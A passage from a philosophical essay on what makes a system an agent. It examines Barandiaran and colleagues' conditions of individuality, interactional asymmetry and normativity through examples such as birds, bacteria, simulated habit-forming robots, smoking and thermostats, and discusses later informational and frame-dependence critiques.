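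Modulation easily accounts for the gliding bird. The wind carries the bird, but the bird sets the angle of its wings, which determines how the wind moves it. A system doesn't have to modulate all the time, and in an extreme case it might only be able to halt a coupling, as a mussel does by shutting its shell. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) paraphrases the condition as the capacity to initiate actions. This is useful shorthand, but it reintroduces "action" into the explanation of agency, and it fits neither the bird, which didn't start the wind, nor the mussel.

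### Parameters and variables

A toy example with numbers makes the equations easier to follow, and also exposes a weakness in them. Imagine a small bird in a closed nest box. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the bird produces no heat of its own, and that the bird and the air in the box warm up and cool down equally easily. Heat passes between them at a rate that depends on k, which measures how badly the feathers insulate:

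body's change per minute = −k × (body temperature − air temperature)

air's change per minute = +k × (body temperature − air temperature)

When its body cools to 38°C, the bird fluffs its feathers and halves k.

| Moment | Body | Air | k | Body's change per minute | Air's change per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40°C | 20°C | 0.10 | −2.0°C | +2.0°C |
| Just before fluffing | 38°C | 22°C | 0.10 | −1.6°C | +1.6°C |
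| Just after fluffing | 38°C | 22°C | 0.05 | −0.8°C | +0.8°C |

At every moment the bird and the air change each other's temperature by the same amount, so the coupling is symmetrical. But only the bird changes k. Here k is the p of the third equation, T is the few seconds of fluffing, and H is the rule "at 38°C, lower k by 0.05". The size of the box also belongs to Q, but the bird can't change it.

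Now suppose that a second modeller counts the position of the feathers as part of the bird's state. In this model k is one of the variables in S, and the first equation describes how both k and body temperature change, so the third equation is no longer needed. The bird and the numbers are the same, but the model now contains two coupled systems and no modulation.

Barandiaran and colleagues tried to block this move. They argued that p can include constraints that nobody could redescribe as variables to restore the symmetry, and that some of these are non-holonomic. A holonomic constraint can be expressed as an equation about positions, like the wire that a bead slides along. The edge of a cliff is a non-holonomic constraint, because the ground stops a body from sinking into it but not from leaving it. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama give another example,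 a ball rolling on an elastic blanket. The ball's path depends on the shape of the blanket, and the ball's movement keeps changing that shape.

I doubt that this solves the problem, since a modeller with enough patience can include the shape of the blanket among the variables too.

A parked car's wheels are also under a non-holonomic constraint, but the car isn't acting. Barandiaran and colleagues conceded in their conclusion that the modeller often chooses what counts as a parameter and what counts as a variable, and that a principled account of asymmetry was still missing.

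The third equation is also easy to satisfy. A pressure cooker's valve opens at a certain steam pressure, so the cooker's state changes the terms of its exchange with the kitchen. The equation doesn't exclude the cooker, though the 2009 account does, because the cooker isn't an individual in its own right. Barandiaran and colleagues suspected that further progress would require linking asymmetry to normative regulation. The example of the bird suggests why, since its feathers move in response to its own condition and the movement helps to keep it alive, however a modeller writes the equations.

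### How the conditions come apart

Barandiaran and colleagues compared five cases in a table, to show that a system can meet some of the conditions without being an agent. Their verdicts were:

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
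| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming by a metabolism-dependent mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas fails the first condition, individuality, because only the container holds it together. A person with a tremor is an individual, and the movements come from their own body, but no norm generated by the person's organization applies to those movements. So the shaking is not their action, although they do act when they reach for a glass with the same hand.

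However, Barandiaran and colleagues gave an odd reason for saying that the tremor meets the asymmetry condition. They wrote that the person is the "energetic and dynamic source" of the movements, which sounds like the energy account they had just rejected. The tremor might also meet the condition if asymmetry is defined by modulation, since a shaking hand can lose its grip on a cup and so change how the person and the cup affect each other. But they also said that an agent is not driven to act by an isolated mechanism inside it, and a tremor looks like a good example of movement driven that way. By this standard, it would fail the asymmetry condition as well.

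The kitten is a harder case. Its mother pulls it close and it warms up. Barandiaran and colleagues said that the kitten fails the asymmetry condition, because the mother drives the coupling, but meets the normativity condition, because the warmth keeps its temperature within the limits it needs to survive. They made the same point about a patient during an operation. The operation satisfies a norm that the patient's body sets, but the surgeon performs it.

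This doesn't fit the condition as they stated it elsewhere, that the system regulates its activity by its own norms. One of the kitten's norms is satisfied, but the kitten regulates nothing. Perhaps the table records only whether the system has norms of its own, but then the person with the tremor should pass too, since their body has norms like any other. Or perhaps it records whether the interaction satisfies one of those norms. That would explain the verdicts on the kitten and the tremor, but it would also mean that a bacterium that swims into poison doesn't meet the normativity condition. Only successful behaviour could then be action, even though Barandiaran and colleagues introduced norms so that an agent could fail.

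The better reading is that the kitten fails both the asymmetry and normativity conditions. The final verdict is the same, since the kitten still isn't an agent with respect to being warmed. (A real kitten that crawls towards its mother or cries for her is a different case, because the full definition applies to one coupling at a time.) But this reading is a problem for the theory. If normativity means regulating by one's own norms, and regulating is a kind of modulating, then anything that meets the normativity condition also meets the asymmetry condition. The conditions are then less like three independent tests and more like a series in which each builds on the one before.

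### The whole system and its reflexes

Barandiaran and colleagues thought it almost logically necessary that modulation come from the whole system rather than from a controller with a fixed rule. A system's norms depend on its whole organization, and its needs change with its condition, so a part that always follows the same rule can't respond to those changes.

If a fixed mechanism fluffs the toy bird's feathers at 38°C whatever else is going on, it will do so even when the bird has a fever and needs to lose heat. If the bird's general condition can shift the threshold, the mechanism is part of what the bird as a whole is doing. The argument therefore counts against controllers that nothing else in the system can influence. It doesn't show that an agent can't have a specialized controller, although the wording of the requirement suggests this.

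Reflexes are a difficult case for this requirement, and Barandiaran and colleagues left them as an open question. When something flies at your face, you blink before you have noticed it, and the blink protects your eye. The blink changes your coupling with the environment in a way that helps to maintain you, as the definition requires, but a small circuit produces it with little involvement from the rest of you. Many people would happily accept that a blink is not an action, but it is harder to say that a simple animal whose whole behaviour consists of reflexes never acts.

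Few reflexes are completely isolated, though. People who wear contact lenses learn to hold back the blink. A diver's balance on the ledge depends on reflexes she never thinks about, but the dive is still an action. A reasonable test is whether the rest of the system can adjust, suppress or use the reflex. This makes agency a matter of degree in such cases, which the yes-or-no table doesn't allow for.

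### Attempts to measure asymmetry

Barandiaran and colleagues hoped that measures of energy and information might eventually complement the idea of modulation. Most later attempts use information. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) measure an agent's empowerment, which is how much its actions can influence what it observes, and its plasticity, which is how much its observations influence its actions. They speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if it has some empowerment and some plasticity.

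They also prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. An agent and an environment are the same kind of object in their mathematics, so swapping the labels on their signals turns one into the other. Whenever an agent passes their test, its environment therefore passes too. This is the right result for their example of two poker players, each of whom is the other's environment, but the wrong one for their example of a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. The lever doesn't affect the light in the first room, partly controls it in the middle rooms, and fully controls it in the last. The measures describe the mouse's growing control well, but if the mouse responds to the lights in the middle rooms, the lights and levers also count as an agent.

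*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) adds a test with three conditions. The available state must not fully determine the action, the action must affect what happens next, and predicting forwards must leave a different amount of uncertainty from inferring backwards. A double pendulum, which takes no actions, shows almost no difference between the two. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) reports a clear difference in 21 agents trained by trial and error, averaging −0.56 with a spread of 0.22. The negative sign means that predicting the next state from the current state and action was harder than inferring from the next state what had preceded it.

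A tremor would probably pass these tests. Someone watching can't fully predict each jerk of the hand, the jerks affect what happens next, and we have no reason to expect the uncertainty to be equal in both directions. The tests also require somebody to decide in advance which variable is the action, which is what we were trying to determine for the diver and the person who slipped.

Intervening on a system is more informative than observing it. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) change one element of a simulated system, rerun it and see how far the effects spread. In principle, a simulation could repeat the same moment at the edge with only the diver's leg muscles changed, so thousands of dives would be unnecessary. The researchers tested 2,000 pairs of rules for cellular automata, with ten cells as the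 system and 200 as the environment. The system influenced the environment more than the environment influenced it in 725 pairs and less in 900. The remaining 375 scored zero.

The balance between inward and outward influence depended on the set-up. For one pair of rules, widening the system from six cells to twenty turned a clear inward dominance into a slight outward one, although this also changed which rule governed the extra cells. Their comparison of two simple controllers is more damaging for any purely informational measure. Each controller receives a random signal and has to produce a matching response despite some noise. One tries to match the signal and does so 78.8% of the time, while the other tries to do the opposite and matches it 21.2% of the time. Their information scores are identical, because a reversed message carries as much information as the original, and inward and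 outward influence are exactly balanced in both. So a good regulator doesn't need to dominate its environment, and the amount of influence doesn't show whether the influence does any good.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) addresses the link with norms by proposing that a system is an agent when something in its own organization anticipates a future state and modulates its coupling with the environment before that state fully arrives. A diver who brings their hands together before reaching the water fits this well, but a tremor doesn't. The bacterium is less clear because it responds to how the sugar concentration has just changed, which predicts the near future only while the gradient continues in the same direction.

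### When the environment is another agent

So far we have assumed that we know where the system ends. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit*, tried to measure that too. Integrated information is, roughly, how much a system's behaviour changes when you cut it at its weakest point and replace the signals across the cut with noise. Their model has two very large groups of simple units, an "agent" and an "environment". The agent's units are connected to one another with strength r, but the environment's units are not connected to one another. The connections between the two groups have strength c in both directions.

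Near a critical point, where r + c² = 2, integration grows without limit both for the agent alone and for the agent and environment together. The agent's integration grows in proportion to r and the pair's in proportion to c², so the agent is more integrated when c is below 1 and the pair is more integrated when c is above 1. For example, r is 1.36 and c² is 0.64 when c is 0.8, while r is 0.56 and c² is 1.44 when c is 1.2. If the coupling is strong enough, the pair is therefore a better candidate for a single unit than the agent.

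Aguilera and Di Paolo then built an agent from two groups that inhibit each other, and used a search program to find connection strengths that kept it integrated in five different environments. It stayed integrated across a much wider range of environments. They interpret this as self-regulation that preserves the agent's integrity. But the connection strengths stay fixed after the search, so nothing in the model clearly corresponds to the change in p in the third equation, and the model is more informative about individuality than about modulation.

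Pregnancy is a real case of very strong coupling. *Pregnant Agencies* (Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher, 2020) argues that the mother and the fetus are both agents who participate in the pregnancy, and that the fetus is not a passive occupant of the mother's body. The individuality condition is already hard to apply here, because biologists disagree about when an embryo becomes an individual, and some hold that it doesn't until its organs have formed. Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher therefore replace individuality with individuation, the continuing process by which a living thing produces itself and distinguishes itself from its surroundings. This lets them look for the beginnings of agency as early as implantation, when the embryo attaches to the womb.

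Asymmetry is also difficult to apply to a fetus, because its environment is largely another agent, the mother, who regulates the coupling for reasons of her own. In this case, it is false that the environment typically doesn't modulate the coupling. The definition can still work if we apply it twice, once with the fetus as S and once with the mother as S, and ask which changes in the coupling each of them produces. A fetus that moves in response to its mother's touch could be an agent in that exchange, even if it is as passive as the kitten in how it keeps warm.

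The pregnancy itself is a harder case. Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher describe it as a new level of organization with its own process of individuation. McGann discusses a similar question about social interactions, which can take on a momentum that none of the participants controls. De Jaegher and Froese had declined to call such an interaction an agent because we don't normally think of interactions as having a perspective, but McGann notes that they did not analyse the question in depth.

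## A simulated habit that keeps itself going: agency without metabolism

Barandiaran and colleagues held that an agent doesn't need a metabolism, only an organization with similar properties. But they didn't work out a non-living example, and the bacterium, the diver and the kitten all have a metabolism, so a reader may suspect that the three conditions are an indirect test for being alive. Until somebody works out a non-living example, agency without life is only a logical possibility.

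Enactive researchers have since developed habits further than any other candidate. Psychologists once took habits seriously. William James called animals bundles of habit, and Edward Thorndike proposed a law that a response becomes more strongly connected to a situation the more often the two occur together. Behaviourists then reduced a habit to the probability that a stimulus triggers a response, and researchers who thought of the mind as a computer mostly lost interest in habits.

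In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) returned to something closer to the older idea. They treated a habit as a pattern of behaviour that lasts because performing it strengthens whatever produces it. They compared it to a trail across a field. People walk where the grass is thin, which keeps it thin, but if they stop, the grass grows back.

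### A controller whose records fade

Egbert and Barandiaran built a simulated robot that forms such trails in its own behaviour. The trails run through the space of the robot's sensorimotor states, not through physical space. A state is the list of current values of all the robot's sensors and motors. A robot with one light sensor and one motor has a state of two numbers, so we can draw that state as a point on a square. As the robot moves, the point traces a curve.

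The robot's controller stores records of this curve, called nodes. Each node contains the robot's state when it made the node, the speed at which each sensor and motor value was changing at that moment, and a weight, which starts at zero. The controller then follows five rules, where "distance" means the distance between a node's recorded state and the robot's current state, with every value scaled to run from 0 to 1:

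1. closeness = 2 / (1 + exp(1000 × distance²))
2. influence = 2 / (1 + exp(−0.0025 × weight))
3. density = the sum, over the nodes, of influence × closeness
4. change in weight per unit of time = −1 + 10 × closeness
5. change in motors per unit of time = (1 / density) × the sum, over the nodes, of influence × closeness × (recorded velocity + pull)

Closeness is 1 when the robot is in exactly the recorded state, about 0.15 at a distance of 0.05, and practically zero at a distance of 0.1. So the robot's movements depend almost entirely on nodes it made in very similar situations.

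The weight rule makes the records fade and also restores them. Suppose the robot moves in a loop that returns it to a node every 10 time units, and it spends one of those units right on the node. The node loses 10 and gains 10 on each lap, so its weight holds steady. If the robot slows down so that a lap takes 20 time units, the node loses a net 10 per lap. A node that the robot never revisits has about 15% of its original influence after 1,000 time units and about 1% after 2,000.

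The robot adds a new node only where the density is below 1. When the old nodes along a familiar route have faded enough, it adds new ones there, much as a cell replaces its molecules while keeping its organization. New nodes have no effect on the motors for their first 10 time units. Without this delay, the newest nodes would dominate, and the robot would tend to continue what it had just been doing instead of returning to an older pattern.

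The motor rule takes a weighted average of what the nearby nodes recorded. Each node pulls the robot towards its recorded state, but the pull leaves out any part of the difference that lies along the recorded velocity. *Corrigendum* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2015) corrects the formula for this, which was misprinted in the 2014 paper. For example, a robot might have two motors, no sensors and a single node at (0.5, 0.5) with a recorded velocity of (0, 0.1). If the motors are now at (0.45, 0.48), the difference from the node is (0.05, 0.02). The 0.02 lies along the recorded velocity, so it drops out and leaves a pull of (0.05, 0). Adding the recorded velocity to this pull gives the motors' rate of change, (0.05, 0.1). The second motor value repeats the recorded change while the first moves back towards its recorded value.

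None of these rules refers to a reward, a goal or a light. How the robot comes to respond to a light depends on its history, body and surroundings.

### What the robots did

In the simplest experiment, the robot moved along a line with a light at one point. A fixed formula drove it back and forth between 1.5 and 3.5 units from the light for 20 time units. The controller then took over, and the robot kept oscillating at about the same amplitude, speed and distance from the light. When Egbert and Barandiaran moved it back to its starting point, it soon returned to the same oscillation. The robot could not have learned every behaviour, however. For example, because the nodes don't record the time, it could not learn to change its rhythm after ten seconds unless something it sensed or did marked the moment.

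The second experiment provides better evidence of self-maintenance than copying a movement does. Egbert and Barandiaran gave the robot two wheels and two light sensors, and trained it for 100 time units to approach the light directly, to approach it with a wiggle, or to avoid it. Afterwards they moved it to a random place every 50 time units. It kept approaching or avoiding the light as it had been trained to, for longer than the original nodes could have remained effective without reinforcement. The training had ended, so by then the robot's own behaviour was sustaining the pattern.

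The third experiment involved no training. The robot started with 5,000 randomly generated nodes, but it still fell into repeated patterns, such as circling the light in a square with rounded corners. Egbert and Barandiaran sorted one robot's patterns into five groups by eye. Some patterns would have lasted indefinitely, while others brought about their own end. For example, a robot turned in tight loops that drifted towards the light until it reached states where different nodes took over.

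Egbert and Barandiaran (2022), in *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, later simplified the fading. In this version a node starts with a weight of 1,000, loses 5 per time unit, and has no influence once its weight reaches zero, so an unvisited node lasts 200 time units. But a single time unit spent exactly at a node adds 2,000, enough for another 400. A well-practised pattern can therefore survive a long gap without practice. One robot performed a pattern of squarish loops from roughly time 750 to 1,200, and briefly returned to it three times in the last 500 time units. Egbert and Barandiaran chose this robot from ten because its behaviour was varied; some of the others quickly settled into one pattern and stayed there.

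They ran the same simulation with robots that responded to sound instead of light. Habits formed with the same sense resembled one another more than they resembled habits formed with the other. This suggests that the way each robot's sensations changed as it moved limited which patterns could keep themselves going, so the habits weren't simply leftovers from random movement.

### The habit, not the robot, as the individual

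In this model, the habit is a better candidate for agency than the robot, because Egbert and Barandiaran didn't specify the habit in advance. They decided what the robot's body consisted of and where it ended, so the robot fails the individuality condition for the same reason as any other machine.

In *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, Egbert (2018) applied the three conditions to this kind of simulation and argued that certain self-maintaining structures in it qualify as autonomous individuals. Such a structure includes the robot's repeated movements and sensations as well as the nodes, because the nodes fade if anything prevents the robot from carrying out the pattern. The norm is the structure's viability, which depends on the robot repeating the pattern often enough. The modulation is a change in how the robot interacts with its surroundings that helps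 the pattern survive when those surroundings change. In a simple example, the robot returned to its oscillation after Egbert and Barandiaran moved it.

Egbert also pointed out that interactional asymmetry and normativity depend on each other, and described the third condition as norm-driven modulation of the interaction. The kitten fails the condition under that description, contrary to the 2009 table.

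It is harder to tell whether a habit regulates anything by its own norms or only behaves in a way that happens to suit them. Egbert examined this by comparing the habit's adaptation with two kinds of bacterial swimming, one that depends on metabolism and one that doesn't. Under the 2014 rules, the answer is mixed. If every node near the robot's current state fades by the same proportion, dividing by density cancels the change and the motors do exactly what they did before, so a habit close to extinction produces the same movements as a thriving one. In this respect, the habit resembles a bacterium whose sensors work the same way whether it is starving or full.

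The 2022 rules come closer to the bacteria that Egbert and colleagues simulated, which kept swimming when they were hungry. Once the active nodes around the robot's current state are nearly gone, its motors change at random until it reaches familiar states again or starts a new pattern. So the loss of a habit does affect the robot's behaviour. But the random changes may lead to a different habit, which doesn't restore the one that faded. This looks more like a robot that tends to have some habit or other than like an individual preserving itself.

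Di Paolo and Thompson's doubt about computers in general also arises here. The nodes fade because a programmer wrote a "−1", and nothing in the simulation puts the program itself at risk. A defender can reply that a cell doesn't maintain the laws of chemistry either, and that the program plays the part of those laws in the simulated world. This reply is fair as far as the pattern of dependence goes, but it doesn't show that a physical computer running the program contains a precarious thing. Egbert and Barandiaran didn't claim that it does. They acknowledged that their model has no thermodynamics and offered it as a proof of concept. They demonstrated that a pattern of behaviour can have the circular organization that the individuality condition requires without involving any chemistry.

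### From one habit to a network

Egbert and Barandiaran left open whether a single habit could be an agent or whether agency requires many habits that regulate one another. In *Sensorimotor Life*, Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran (2017) developed a theory of the second kind. Its central idea is sensorimotor autonomy, an agent's capacity to sustain and regulate the structures that generate its behaviour.

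The basic unit is a sensorimotor scheme, an organized way of coordinating movement and sensation, such as reaching for a cup. A scheme depends both on pathways in the brain and body and on the world responding in regular ways. If you turn your head to the left, for instance, the scene shifts to the right. You could not keep up the scheme of looking around if your sensations stopped changing predictably as you moved.

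Schemes also support one another. A violinist can hardly practise fingering properly without bowing, or bowing without fingering, and both get worse when she stops playing. If she injures her left hand, her bowing will also suffer after a few months, even though her right arm is fine. Her skills have the same kind of organization as the heart and lungs, which also depend on each other, but the decline takes months rather than minutes.

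Such a network can generate norms at two levels. At the level of a single scheme, certain conditions must hold for a person to complete and repeat it, so a violinist can misjudge a shift of the hand and correct it. At the level of the network, some ways of acting are better than others because they fit with the rest of what the person does and help to keep it going. As Segundo-Ortin reports the theory, a person prefers a habitual and comfortable movement even when another would reach the goal equally well. The violinist keeps her usual bow grip even though another would produce the same note. On this theory, an act belongs to the agent when it helps to sustain the network of schemes that makes up the agent.

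Unlike the bacterium's norms, these don't come from metabolic needs. People don't need to play the violin to stay alive, and playing a wrong note doesn't bring them closer to dying.

The simulated robots only partly illustrate this theory. Egbert and Barandiaran showed that one habit can shape which others form, since a robot that always avoids the light can't develop habits that involve bright light. But this influence doesn't show that the habits depend on each other. To show that by Di Paolo and Thompson's test, a scientist would have to stop each habit in turn and see whether the other died out. The drifting loops that ended in a different pattern come closest to mutual dependence, because they took the robot to states where other nodes controlled it. If that pattern had regularly led back to the loops, the two would have begun to form a network.

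### Smoking and self-sacrifice

Acts that harm the body are a problem for any theory that derives norms from survival. Lighting a cigarette is clearly a skilful act, even though it harms the smoker's body. If metabolism were the only source of norms, smoking would have to be either a failed attempt to stay healthy or something that merely happens to the smoker, like a tremor, and neither is plausible.

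Habits can resolve this problem. Lighting the cigarette strengthens the habit of smoking, which makes the next cigarette more likely, so the act succeeds by the norm of the habit even though it fails by the norm of the body. The 2009 definition allows this because it requires only that the modulation help maintain some of the processes that make up the system. Barandiaran and colleagues also expected several autonomous organizations to overlap in the same living material.

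Egbert and Barandiaran describe a simpler case of the conflict, a standard finding that a rat short of salt takes the most familiar route to water instead of the route to the saltiest water. Its habit leads it away from what its body needs. Egbert and Barandiaran were also trying to find out how habits and bodily needs might come to match, by linking the robot's habits to a simulated blood-sugar level.

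But if each habit sets its own norm, then every cigarette counts as a success and no habit can be bad by its own standard. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese (2019), in *The Enactive Approach to Habits*, argue that this problem arises from treating habits as isolated units. A person's habits depend on one another, so we can judge each by how it affects the rest. They define a bad habit as one that sustains itself but seriously impairs the person's well-being by overriding other habits that the situation calls for. By this definition, a smoker who misses half of his daughter's school play to smoke outside has a bad habit, even if his lungs are healthy. The definition also makes sense of quitting as acting against one strong habit for the sake of many others.

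This works well for somebody whose other habits conflict with smoking, but less well for an addict whose friends, income and daily routine all revolve around the drug. Here the addiction overrides very little, because it has already replaced most of what it would have overridden. We can still say that the addict's well-being suffers, but only if well-being means something more than the smooth running of the addict's current habits. The body is an obvious source of that further standard, and so are the people around the addict.

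Self-sacrifice is a harder case. A firefighter who goes back into a burning building to rescue a child, knowing that she will probably die, ends her metabolism and all her habits. Someone could say that her act belongs to a way of life she has kept up for years, and that we should judge the general pattern rather than the single case, just as we still count a bacterium as an agent when it swims up a sugar gradient into a trap. But the bacterium has failed by its own norm, whereas if the child survives, the firefighter has done what she set out to do.

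In *Towards autonomous artificial agents?*, Chanet and Eubelen (2019) used four real-life cases to argue that autonomy isn't the same as behavioural self-maintenance and can sometimes violate it. Even without going that far, we can concede that the firefighter breaks the fifth clause of the 2009 definition if the clause applies to every act separately. A less radical repair is to say that a system must maintain itself to have norms at all, but that once it is complex enough it can adopt norms it would die for. This repair leaves the minimal cases unchanged, and it means that self-maintenance explains how the firefighter became an agent but not why going back was a success.

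### Is this too permissive?

If agency doesn't require metabolism, we risk counting many things as agents that hardly anyone would call agents. A trail across a field, for example, fades when nobody walks on it, and walking on it restores it. A tune stuck in someone's head seems to work in a similar way.

The trail fails for two reasons. Most of the people who cross the field would still cross it if the trail disappeared, so the walking is an outside process that the trail depends on, as a plant depends on sunlight, and not part of a closed network. The trail also does nothing to change the conditions under which people use it. If a new gate draws the walkers to another corner of the field, the grass grows back. The tune comes closer, since the remembering and the replaying both happen inside one person. But it's hard to identify anything the tune modulates to keep itself going, and stopping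 it leaves the rest of the person's mental life much as it was.

Real habits, unlike the simulated ones, also depend on a living body. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that a group of people, or a person together with a device, can satisfy the three conditions without being alive as a whole. But she adds that the living parts ensure that such a system does so. A critic could say the same of the smoker's habit, which would not exist without the smoker's metabolism. That doesn't make metabolism the source of the habit's norms, any more than a violinist's need for food explains why a note is out of tune. But human habits can't establish that norms of this kind could exist without anything living to support them. The only evidence for that here is the simulation, which is evidence about a pattern of organization, not about a working physical example.

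Egbert and Barandiaran's account of how a habit maintains itself provides a test for a non-living candidate. The pattern must tend to vanish if left alone, and carrying it out must restore it. A researcher can check the first condition by preventing the candidate from carrying out the pattern while everything else continues, and seeing whether the pattern fades. Pausing the program isn't enough, because that stops the fading too. To check the second condition, she can allow the behaviour again before the pattern has gone, and see whether the behaviour restores it, rather than an engineer or a backup. A thermostat's setting doesn't fade if the heating is disconnected for a month, and neither does a file on a disk, even one in which a language-model agent has described itself. A candidate that passes must still modulate its coupling by its own norms to count as an agent, but one that fails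 has not shown that it keeps itself going.

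## The thermostat: whether agency depends on the observer

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 20°C and off when it gets warmer. Franklin and Graesser accepted that their definition makes it an agent. By the three conditions, the thermostat seems not to be one, since it does nothing to keep itself going. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that facts about the thermostat alone are not enough to decide whether it is an agent.

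"Agency Is Frame-Dependent", written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, approaches the question from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to behave. It starts from the 2009 account and argues that an observer must make an arbitrary choice before judging any of that account's three conditions. A full set of these choices is a reference frame. The frame has four parts rather than three because the paper divides normativity into having a goal and adapting one's behaviour to it.

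### Four choices about a thermostat

The observer first has to decide where the thermostat ends. They could draw the line around the plastic box on the wall, include the boiler it controls, or count only the switch and treat the temperature sensor as part of the surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing.

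The second choice is which causal variables to include, and it bears on whether the thermostat is the source of its action. The argument relies on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which proposed a way to find agents by experiment. The paper defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects.

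Their main example is a mouse on an icy floor with three squares in a row. The mouse starts in the middle and goes left or right, but it slips and ends up on the wrong side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, and heading left gets it 30% of the time. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and the mouse starts heading left once it has had a chance to learn this. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't change if somebody widens the pipe.

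The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, such as the slipperiness of the ice or the placing of the cheese, and records which other mechanisms change in response. A variable is a decision if its mechanism responds in the right way. The goal is the variable that the decision rule still responds to after the experimenter has cut off that variable's further effects.

Suppose somebody replaces the heater with a cooler. When the room falls to 19°C, the thermostat switches the cooler on, the room gets colder, and the cooler stays on. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the switch the other way round, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the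 training process adapts but the finished program generally doesn't.

The choice of variables also affects what the procedure finds within a given system. If the model leaves out the comfort of the people in the room, the procedure labels the room's temperature as the goal. If the model leaves out the thermostat's switching, the procedure labels the heater's output as the decision. Kenton and colleagues concluded that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the frame. In their original abstract, they promised to discover agents from empirical data. In the abstract in Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, they added "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". A critical commenter on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Discovering Agents*, goes further and objects that the split between ordinary variables and mechanisms is itself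 arbitrary.

The third choice is which goal to credit. Researchers who try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour have known since the late 1990s that one answer always fits, namely that every outcome is worth zero. If nothing matters, every action is equally good, so whatever the system does is optimal. The table compares a working thermostat with one whose switch has stuck in the "on" position:

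| Goal credited | Working thermostat | Thermostat stuck on |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the room near 20°C | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Make the room as warm as possible | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| None (every outcome is worth zero) | Fits | Fits |

Abel and colleagues add that an observer could credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to exclude such goals as meaningless.

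Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) offer a partial solution in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They agree that anything counts as an agent if it can be assigned a goal that every outcome satisfies equally, but point out that such a goal doesn't help predict what the agent will do. They call an agent non-trivial only if its policy changes when something else about the situation changes. Neither thermostat in the table meets this condition, because each follows one fixed rule whatever anyone does to the heater.

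The last choice concerns what counts as adapting. The thermostat turns the heating on at 18°C and off at 22°C, so we could say it adapts because its output changes with its input. But it follows the same rule both times, so we could equally say it never adapts. Abel and colleagues cite a general result that any policy is adaptive or not depending on which changes in behaviour one treats as meaningful.

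### Having a boundary and making one

For Abel and colleagues, individuality means having a boundary that separates a system from its surroundings, and they object that an observer can draw many plausible boundaries. The 2009 account by Barandiaran and colleagues also starts from the observation that observers can in principle separate a system from its environment however they like. They wrote that the problem is to justify one separation over the others. They proposed that the network of interdependent processes determines the boundary, and they called this an objective criterion.

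The thermostat fails the test of self-maintenance whether or not we count the boiler as part of it. Its metal strip, contacts and casing don't keep one another in existence, and the boiler only adds more parts that an engineer has to repair. Moving the boundary would change the verdict only if it then included something that does maintain itself, such as the engineer.

Abel and colleagues argue that agency depends on a frame because it consists of several properties that each depend on one. But a system that lacks one of these properties in every frame isn't an agent in any frame, however much the other properties vary. Their claims are also more limited than their conclusion. For example, they claim that in some cases two reasonable choices of variables give opposite answers about the source of action, but this doesn't establish that the answer varies for every system.

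The argument about adapting also uses the word in a different sense from the 2009 definition, in which an adaptive change is one that helps to keep the system going. A thermostat's switching maintains the temperature of a room. Whether we describe the switching as a change in behaviour or as an unchanging rule doesn't affect whether it helps to keep the thermostat going.

A reward of zero fits any behaviour, which is a problem for anyone who infers goals from behaviour. Barandiaran and colleagues thought behaviour alone was weak evidence for any of the three conditions, and wanted researchers to look at how a system is organized. A bacterium's need for sugar follows from its chemistry, so a biologist can discover it in a cell that isn't moving. People may still dispute whether a need amounts to a norm, but a reward of zero doesn't fit the chemistry the way it fits behaviour.

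The argument does count against interactional asymmetry, since the modeller's choice between parameters and variables is much like the choice of causal variables. The thermostat with and without its designers is a weaker example, because those are two different systems and it is not surprising that one adapts and the other doesn't.

### Whether a cell's network is a modeller's choice

Even a self-made boundary might depend on the observer, if the network of processes exists only in the scientist's diagram. If we describe a candle flame as one process, burning, there is nothing for that process to be interdependent with. But we can also divide burning into steps. Heat melts the wax, the wick draws the liquid up, more heat turns it into vapour, and the vapour burns and produces the heat. Each step stops if the others do, so the flame now looks like a network of the required kind, although only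 the level of detail in our description has changed.

The timescale of observation also matters. Many proteins last for hours, so a biologist who watched a cell for one second would find that hardly any of them depended on the cell making new ones. Over a day, the biologist would see nearly the whole network of dependencies.

The best enactive reply is that these choices affect what a scientist can see, not whether the dependencies exist. The short observation misses something that the long one reveals, and the coarse description of the flame leaves out steps that really occur. No level of detail or length of observation will reveal a thermostat making its own parts. But if the finer description is the right one, the flame meets the criterion, and the account has to exclude it for some other reason, most plausibly that it doesn't regulate its exchanges with its surroundings.

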